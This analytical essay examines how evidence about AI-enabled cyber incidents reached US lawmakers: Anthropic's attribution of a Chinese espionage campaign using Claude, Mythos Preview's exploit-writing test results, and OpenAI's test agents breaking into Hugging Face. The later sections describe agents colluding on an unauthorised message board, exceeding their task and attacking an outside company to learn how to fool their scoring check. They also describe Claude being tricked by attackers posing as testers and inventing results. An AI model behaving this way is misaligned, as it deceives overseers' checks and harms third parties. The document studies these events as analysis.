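Anthropic gave its reasons five weeks later in written testimony to Congress, which appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, listed three kinds of evidence. The hackers had hidden behind a sophisticated network that yielded technical evidence of their identity. Their targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. They also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks,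 and took Chinese national holidays off.

The network could be the best evidence, for example if investigators had seen the same equipment in earlier Chinese operations, but Graham gave no details. Working hours and holidays suggest where the attackers live, but they don't show whether the attackers work for the government, since a criminal gang in Shanghai would take the same holidays. The choice of targets is weak evidence too, because many governments would like to spy on large technology companies.

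The three clues are much stronger together if they are independent. Suppose an official starts with a one-in-five chance that Chinese state hackers were responsible, and each clue is five times as likely to appear if they were responsible than if they were not. Three independent clues multiply the odds by 125, which raises the chance to about 97 per cent. But anyone impersonating Chinese state hackers would imitate all three habits at once. The official would then have something closer to one clue than three, and one clue raises the chance only to about 56 per cent. High confidence may well have been justified, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing more about the network.

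### The security researchers' objections

Murray (2025) noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that some respected experts saw the case as a sign of what was coming and urged defenders to invest at once. Others were annoyed, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces an attack leaves behind, such as internet addresses and files. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces, and independent researchers can use them to test a company's claims.

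According to the news site CyberScoop, security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained no actionable intelligence. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "marketing guff", a remark the AI Incident Database reproduces from a BleepingComputer article. BleepingComputer had asked for technical information but received no reply.

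Anthropic agreed with part of Beaumont's argument. It wrote that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. They disagree about whether familiar techniques matter more when software can run them quickly against many targets. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified beside Graham, argued that they do. He cited figures that organisations take a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers can exploit some known flaws on a large scale within a median of five days. A defender with the right detection software may still fail to stop an attack if nobody reads the alerts in time. This is a good argument about AI-assisted attacks in general, but it does not help verify what happened in September.

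Jacob Klein replied for Anthropic that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to share them with the general public. There are respectable reasons for that choice. Technical details can identify a victim that is still repairing its systems. They can also show the hackers which of their machines investigators have found, and so damage an ongoing official investigation. Companies that had to publish complete proof might warn people much later, or not at all. Anthropic's public notice came two months after it detected the campaign, although it had warned affected organisations and the authorities earlier.

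Private sharing meets most of the defenders' needs but leaves the public with nothing to check. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concern about transparency. A company could answer much of that concern without exposing the victims by letting a government agency or an independent security firm inspect the logs, then publishing whether the inspectors agreed about the number of intrusions, the percentage of the work done by AI and the culprit. Soon after the report was published, SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, though it added that this did not make the attribution wrong.

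### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic sells the technology that it was warning about. In the report, it defended continuing to release models that hackers can misuse by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advised security teams to experiment with AI for that purpose. This was probably both sincere advice and advertising.

The company also had policies to promote. Graham asked Congress to make the government's testing centre for AI models permanent in law and to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic had an agreement with the centre to test its models before release, although Graham (2025) stated in his witness disclosure form that neither side paid the other. The chip restrictions also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

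But the story was also embarrassing for Anthropic. Hackers had fooled Claude by pretending to be security testers, and Graham testified that Anthropic took up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack to notice. A company making up a story to sell its product would be unlikely to admit that the product makes up credentials. The web summary stated that Claude "occasionally" hallucinated credentials, whereas Graham told Congress in writing that the models "frequently" hallucinated.

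Anthropic's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt that the attack happened, but a better reason to distrust phrases such as "fundamental shift" and to remember that the company chooses which incidents to publish. Anthropic acknowledged this selection in its September 2026 threat report, which CyberScoop quotes as stating that the cases described "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Officials cannot estimate how common AI-run attacks are from cases selected this way.

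### The invitation to Congress

On 26 November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to testify. The committee's letter summarised Anthropic's account fairly accurately. It included the figure of about 30 targets, the claim that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical workload", and the fabricated results. However, the committee left out "we believe" before the claim that the campaign was the first of its kind, and attributed the campaign to China without giving a confidence level. Anthropic was partly at fault for the second omission, because the full report, which the letter cites, gives no confidence level.

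The House Homeland Security Committee's press release the same day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), had the opposite faults. It included the words "high confidence", but stated that the hackers had "executed an autonomous attack against the U.S. company", when they had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), which broke the news of the invitation, called the campaign "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack", again without Anthropic's "we believe". CyberScoop more carefully described a "likely-Chinese" campaign that had used Claude to "automate portions" of the work.

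### The hearing

Graham appeared in Amodei's place before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, but IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that members focused on Anthropic's findings.

In his opening remarks, Graham said that nobody had broken into Anthropic or tampered with Claude. Representative Morgan Luttrell later asked whether the attackers might be "sleeping inside the program now", and Graham said again that they had not infiltrated the company.

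Graham's written statement was more cautious than his speech. He wrote that the attribution was made with "high confidence" and listed the campaign's limitations, including the invented results. When he spoke, he said that Anthropic's investigation had "determined" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group, and he did not mention the invented results. Royal Hansen of Google made a similar change. He wrote that hostile groups were "experimenting with" new AI-enabled malicious software in active operations, but told the members that the groups were "deploying" it.

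Lawmakers then went further. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said the attack showed that hackers could run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction", although people had approved every major step. Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched "the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country that we know of". The hedge "that we know of" was sensible, but he attributed a state-sponsored group's attack to the government itself and described the target as the United States. Graham had described the targets in writing as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not named any. Andy Ogles, the other chairman, said that Anthropic's report showed "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America", and nobody corrected him or Magaziner.

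No member asked Graham how Anthropic knew that the hackers worked for China, or how it had calculated the percentage. Asking might have drawn out the evidence about working hours and the hidden network, which was already in his written statement. Lawmakers had only the company's account of this case, though they later saw test results and demonstrations of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Members mostly used the account to support policies they already favoured. Shri Thanedar and Magaziner cited the threat from China to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips there. Thanedar also wanted to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and Bennie Thompson criticised cuts to the government's cybersecurity staff. Sharing information and hiring cybersecurity staff would be sensible even if Anthropic had blamed the wrong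 country or overestimated Claude's share of the work.

The argument about chips depends much more on the attribution. Graham argued that the hackers had used an American model because American models were the best, and that their choice had allowed Anthropic to catch them. If Chinese companies had enough chips to build equally good models, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." That forecast is plausible, but the case also shows that limiting chip exports does not stop a foreign group from using an American company's model over the internet.

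### What has happened since

Anthropic's claim about capability became easier to believe in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and showed that AI agents could attack a real company's systems. That incident is not evidence about who ran GTG-1002 or how many of its intrusions succeeded. The most detailed public support for Anthropic's claims on those points is still Graham's testimony, which came from Anthropic itself.

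Anthropic explained its attribution better the next time it blamed a government. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the company described a group it called GTG-20006, which had used AI to automate espionage against Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. It also gave one operator's online name and said he spoke Russian. "Consistent with" is vague, since evidence can be consistent with several culprits, but readers could at least compare the company's findings with other people's.

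## Claude Mythos Preview: test results and demonstrations shown to lawmakers

Five months after its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. This time outsiders could test part of the claim. A British government institute ran the model against a simulated company network and published the results along with the test conditions. Members of Congress learned about the model largely from a live demonstration of it robbing a bank.

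### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company had used the model to find "thousands" of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as take control of the computer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one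 the next morning.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model. They were most concerned that the model could combine several small exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models. It also wanted time to build safeguards that would block dangerous requests. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

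In April outsiders could check little of this. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify". For each unreleased report, they published a hash, a short code calculated from the document. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April.

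The number of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic calculated that if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic's procedure was to send the experts the most severe cases, so the 198 may not have been typical.

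Carlini and colleagues also reported failures and costs that would be easy to leave out of a briefing. After several thousand scans, the model had not broken into Linux, the software that runs most servers, from another machine, though it could take full control once it had an ordinary user's access. One run that cost less than $50 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost nearly $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

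### The simulated company network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

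AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it access, but could not "say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

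AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably lowered the result, because the model was still improving as it approached that limit. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker who could pay for more of them might do better.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate on this network precisely. If the true rate were 6.7 per cent, three or more successes in ten would occur only about once in every 40 such tests, and three or fewer would be equally rare if the true rate were 65 per cent. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent, which spans "very unlikely" to "likely" on the American scale for estimative language.

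AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result is about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18 per cent of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Together the results make a real improvement likely, though not a doubling of the success rate.

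The interval accounts only for chance variation in ten attempts on one network. It does not cover the differences between that network and a real company's, which may matter much more. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is only 7 per cent, and a 97 per cent chance if it is 30 per cent. But if a company's staff notice the first attempt and lock the intruder out, there may be no second attempt. An official would learn more from one series of tests against active defenders than from ninety more attempts without them.

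### Three sessions in Washington

The House Homeland Security Committee held two kinds of AI briefing in the same week of April, and only one concerned Mythos Preview.

On 22 April researchers from a centre run by the Department of Homeland Security showed House members "jailbroken" models, which had their safeguards removed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which reprints a Politico article, the researchers concealed the models' names and let members type in questions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had just seen was "very scary". The members had good evidence that such models would answer these questions but little that the plans would work, which someone with relevant expertise would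 have had to check.

The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the committee's staff on their new models in separate classified sessions. The companies discussed the danger to essential services and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models, but what they told the staff about either is not public. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described these sessions and then quoted Pfluger on the previous day's session. The article distinguished between them, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Mythos had scared him.

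Committee members saw Mythos Preview in a closed session on 13 May. Logan Graham, who had testified about the Chinese hackers in December, led the presentation with a colleague. An anonymous committee aide later told reporters that members had seen how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". *New era of cyber threats*, a Politico report (Nickel and Miller, 2026), quotes Lou Correa, a California Democrat, who said Anthropic had shown "how to break into my bank account" and that they could use weaknesses in the code to steal everything in it.

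The June description no longer uses "would" and presents the bank theft as something the model did. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), Garbarino recalls that Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty the accounts, "and it then went and did it." He adds that the model also found and fixed the flaw. The bank was almost certainly a simulation, but none of the three descriptions mentions this.

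Members asked about China, advanced chips and which agencies could use the model, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Garbarino worried that China might be only six to twelve months behind. Watching an American model could not help him judge that forecast about Chinese companies. The published accounts of the session do not mention anyone asking how often the attack failed.

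CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* lists Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee among the members who missed the closed briefing. Committee Democrats also asked for a classified briefing.

### What one successful run can show

A live demonstration is good evidence for a narrow capability claim. If the audience can see that nobody is helping the model, one success proves that the model can do the task at least once under those conditions. The demonstration also gives people who have never seen an exploit some idea of what one is, which a table of test results may not.

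A demonstration is very weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. Even if the presenters had run the attack only once, without choosing a task they expected to work, one success in one attempt would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.5 to 100 per cent for the success rate. In practice, presenters rehearse and choose tasks that work. A company could honestly demonstrate an attack that fails nine times in ten, provided it told the audience about the failures. AISI's result of three successes in ten attempts is an imprecise estimate, but it includes the failed attempts.

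Neither AISI's test nor the demonstration shows how the model would perform against people defending a real network. Only AISI wrote this limitation next to the result, where an analyst could copy it into an assessment. Garbarino remembered the emptied accounts six weeks after the demonstration, but he may never have heard the conditions under which it was run.

Members chose the questions in the April session with the jailbroken models, which was one advantage over a prepared demonstration. Anthropic could have similarly let them pick one of several simulated companies, some with defenders. It could also have shown a failed run and stated how many attempts it had made beforehand. This would have taken a few more minutes and helped show how reliably the model succeeds, the most useful question that nobody is known to have asked.

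### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, thought the announcement exaggerated the immediate danger. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, he objected that the company had tested the model with "sandboxing" turned off. A sandbox confines a program so that a break-in cannot spread to the rest of the computer. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

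The point about sandboxing is fair if he meant the Firefox comparison, which tested one part of the browser by itself. But Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Outsiders could not check it because nobody had fixed the flaws. The "simplified preparation" weakens his second point, since finding a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than in a whole operating system.

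In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport likewise saw solid incremental progress. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on one well-known cybersecurity test, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. This also means that Mythos failed about half as often as its predecessor. Tests become worse at measuring the difference between models as scores near 100 per cent.

In May, Marcus wrote about a different measurement in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Mythos Preview, the estimate was about sixteen hours. Marcus replied that 50 per cent was a low bar, and that METR's graph covered only software development and did not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of such models. The essay does not discuss AISI's network or the briefings in Congress.

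He is right that a company could not sell a product that fails half the time. But an attacker can often discard failed attempts, so the same rate may be enough for a break-in. On small, self-contained hacking tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview did much better than half, completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, though six tasks are not many and AISI had only estimates of the human time for some of them.

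The best argument that the alarm was proportionate is that another company caught up quickly. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would spread before long. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. A government that had waited for proof that these abilities worked against defended networks would have lost time it could have used to repair undefended ones.

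The argument supports faster repairs and better tests, but not the impression that the model could empty any bank account on request. Marcus called the demonstration a "proof of concept" that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order". Officials who used the model for their own work later sounded calmer. In August, an adviser at the Department of Transportation told an industry breakfast that the new situation was "not gloom and doom", according to MeriTalk, and the Agriculture Department's head of information security said the department was starting to pilot Mythos.

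### What came of the briefings

The demonstration had its clearest effect on what members asked for. Garbarino said that day that, "after seeing it", he would like the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, to use Mythos for defence. Lawmakers were already pressing for this, so the demonstration probably strengthened a view they already held. The committee's aide said only that the session had "reinforced the urgency".

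The cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing in early June also has a documented link to the model. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, told CyberScoop in May that he was planning a hearing related to Mythos, though he had missed the demonstration. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026) quotes him as saying that models could now find and exploit unknown flaws "on their own at machine speed" across the systems that run nearly everything in the economy. The quoted remarks contain no success rate and nothing about defenders. He then asked his audience to imagine Chinese hackers with such a model, which is a reasonable scenario to plan for but not a test result.

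President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, eight days after the demonstration, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that several technology executives had reportedly objected. The final order asked companies to let the government review their most advanced models for 30 days before release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that the review was voluntary and that the order created no licences.

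Anthropic had been talking to American officials about Mythos since at least April, and OpenAI had briefed the White House that month, so the companies may well have influenced the order. Nothing public connects the order to what the House committee saw. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee described the risk in terms much like Ogles's, saying that models can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input".

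The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions for defending civilian government systems. CISA responded eight days later, in June, with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for installing updates that repair software flaws. Agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether intruders have already used them, CyberScoop reports. They have 180 days to start meeting all the deadlines.

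CISA gave AI as one reason for the directive, warning that it "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and an attack on unpatched systems. This claim is well supported, though CISA worded it cautiously. But the directive also merged and updated two older ones, and CISA probably began work on it before the order, since eight days is a short time to write such a document. CISA might have issued something similar without Mythos.

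The link between the May demonstration and the four bills that House Republicans introduced later in 2026 is even weaker. ExecutiveGov lists the demonstration among the committee's earlier work on AI, which shows only that it came before the bills. One bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents. Another would have CISA help agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, limit what each can access and shut it off if necessary. A third would bring outside AI specialists into CISA. The fourth, sponsored by Ogles, would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology industry. He supported it by citing a recent worldwide failure of Outlook, Microsoft's email service.

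## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, two months after Anthropic's demonstration in Washington, OpenAI's agents broke into computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. It and Hugging Face publicly confirmed the attack within ten days, so officials knew it had happened, whereas they had been unsure whether the Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in Libya. They still had to judge why the agents did it and how likely other agents were to do the same, and the published accounts gave different answers.

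### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

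| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd network activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents that are passing messages, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal software store | Responders find that agents have taken control of the store; leaders do not grasp the importance of the messages |
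| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Hugging Face does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public learns that AI agents did it, but not which model they used or who ran them |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attacker reached OpenAI's data | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
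| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI | OpenAI sees unexpected behaviour but no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both learn that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public learns whose agents they were |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | The public learns the scale of the attack |

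*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation.

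The evidence for this attribution is strong because two companies with separate records found the same credentials and server name, and one of them was making an embarrassing admission. By contrast, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account alone for who ran the Chinese espionage campaign.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was mostly careful. The company said without qualification that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", which its log of more than 17,000 events could support, and admitted that it did not know which model was involved. It suggested that it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely available model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that its own developer was testing. Words such as "attacker" and "campaign" also implied that somebody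 had planned the attack. A minister who read Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July might reasonably have asked which criminals or foreign government had done it. An analyst who assigns probabilities to the possible culprits should therefore reserve some for "none of these".

Inside OpenAI, the warning had become weaker as it passed up the organisation, whereas the reports on Libya and on Gladstone's study became more alarming with each retelling. The on-call staff described the agents' behaviour correctly two weeks before the attack but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

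### Counting the agents

OpenAI invited two employees of the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment other than free use of its models. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to the public.

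An official can draw very different conclusions from these figures about how readily agents join an attack, depending on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most about 3.5 per cent of the total, but they were 58 per cent of those that used the message board. Of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

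Most of the other agents may never have found the board, so the lowest figure does not show that they were restrained. The highest figure does not come from 533 independent trials, because nearly all of these agents were copies of one model reading the same messages. It is good evidence that this model, in this group, was easy to recruit, but it does not show how easily AI agents in general can be recruited.

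### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) described its findings of 21 July as preliminary but was much less cautious about the models' motive. It wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". By this account, they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

METR reached a different conclusion five weeks later. It wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within four hours. But they believed the scoring program would read the record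 of their work and fail them for cheating, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for solutions online. METR had not seen it before publication.

In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face, but the difference between the accounts matters for prevention. A developer can deal with agents that steal answers by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work are a problem wherever people rely on such checks, including in a defence ministry. METR's explanation is therefore more worrying. It also fits the evidence better, because agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them.

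METR had good grounds for writing "seemed". Its investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR warned that these reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It had seen no sign that they lied but could not rule it out. It said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand. METR did not use the words "low", "moderate" or "high", but it told readers far more about the strength of its evidence than Anthropic had with its "high confidence".

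Early press coverage was more favourable to the agents. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) used the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking" and suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined because they thought it would help the group. This contradicts the claim that they did not know what they were doing, though the claim that they meant no harm has held up.

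Anyone who briefed a minister in July using OpenAI's explanation would have needed to correct it in August. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when. OpenAI dated its updates, but its July page still has the sentence beginning "All evidence suggests", and readers have to follow a link at the top to find anything newer.

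### A freak event or a pattern

OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In the same report, it called the attack the first known case of its kind and wrote that hostile groups "will refine" such collectives of agents and use them deliberately. OpenAI gave no likelihood for either the reassuring statement or the alarming one.

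METR could not test the reassurance because its agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions. These did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR had separately documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Those incidents make it hard to treat cheating by agents as rare, although an attack by 700 agents may still be rare.

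OpenAI also reported that, in an experiment after the attack, its models' propensity to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. This is useful evidence that the test conditions contributed, though OpenAI made the measurement itself. Whether the fall is enough depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If the models broke into infrastructure in half of 20,000 runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave 100 runs with break-ins.

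The attack is also relevant to the forecast that Britain's NCSC made about fully automated cyber attacks. No person chose Hugging Face as the target or approved the steps, so the attack was much closer to fully automated than the Chinese campaign was. But OpenAI had removed the agents' safeguards and told them to hack something. Whoever scores the forecast will have to decide whether an accident during a test counts.

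### What a defence intelligence official said

The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, spoke publicly about the incident before the full reports came out. He was at a defence intelligence technology conference that ran from 9 to 12 August in Tampa, Florida, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026*. OpenAI had given a talk about the attack at a security conference a few days earlier.

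Three published accounts of Mathew's remarks differ. GovCIO Media & Research published the first, *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, which ExecutiveGov retold. Shrader (2026) separately summarized the remarks in *The Top 5 Insights for Government from DoDIIS 2026*, written for Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government. All three accounts mostly paraphrase Mathew, so some of the errors may not be his.

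| Statement about the agents | Account | Compared with the companies' and METR's reports |
|---|---|---|
| They were taking a cybersecurity test and broke out of containment | GovCIO Media & Research | Accurate |
| They shared information with one another | GovCIO Media & Research | Accurate |
| It happened at "three major AI companies" | GovCIO Media & Research | Simplified: several companies had breakouts, but the break-in at Hugging Face was the work of OpenAI's agents alone |
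| They broke out to seek information "from each other" | ExecutiveGov | Distorted: they wanted to pass the test, and met while looking for ways to cheat |
| They had "a simple task" | Shrader | Probably mixes July with OpenAI's training runs in May, when agents left notes asking for a missing file |
| They "debated attacking" an outside platform | Shrader | Understated: they attacked it |
| Future major attacks will come from AI agents | GovCIO Media & Research | Added: a forecast, with no likelihood or date |

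GovCIO Media & Research had written that the systems broke out "to gather additional information" and, separately, that they communicated. ExecutiveGov distorted this account by joining the two statements, which made it sound as if the agents had escaped in order to communicate. An official who heard only that version might worry about machines conspiring and overlook the more ordinary problem of software that cheats when it cannot do its job.

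Accounts of Mathew's forecast also differed. GovCIO Media & Research wrote that future attacks "may not" come directly from humans, then quoted him as saying "it will be AI agents". ExecutiveGov softened this to "may increasingly", but opened its article by saying that intelligence officials were "bracing for a future" in which agents replace human hackers. One accident during a test is weak support for such a forecast, though the Chinese campaign and Mythos Preview's test results also support it.

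Shrader reports another of Mathew's examples, in which agents took complete control of an organisation's infrastructure in 13 hours. Shrader does not name the organisation, so readers cannot check the figure.

Mathew's practical advice was sound whatever the agents' motive. About 600 organisations connect to the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, and he wanted clear limits on what agents may do there, because one agent's mistake could spread. With what the companies had already published, he could have introduced that advice like this:

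In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They sent one another messages along the way. OpenAI believes they were trying to get the test answers. Outside researchers are still checking that, and nobody knows how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

### September's messages

In September, Geoffrey Hinton gave members of Congress a closed briefing. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, and he has warned since 2023 that it could escape human control. The same month, President Trump spoke publicly about AI by telephone to a technology conference in Los Angeles. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* quotes him as saying that AI "will not be taking over the rest of the world" and that "The whole thing is a hoax." He also said that "we have to be careful".

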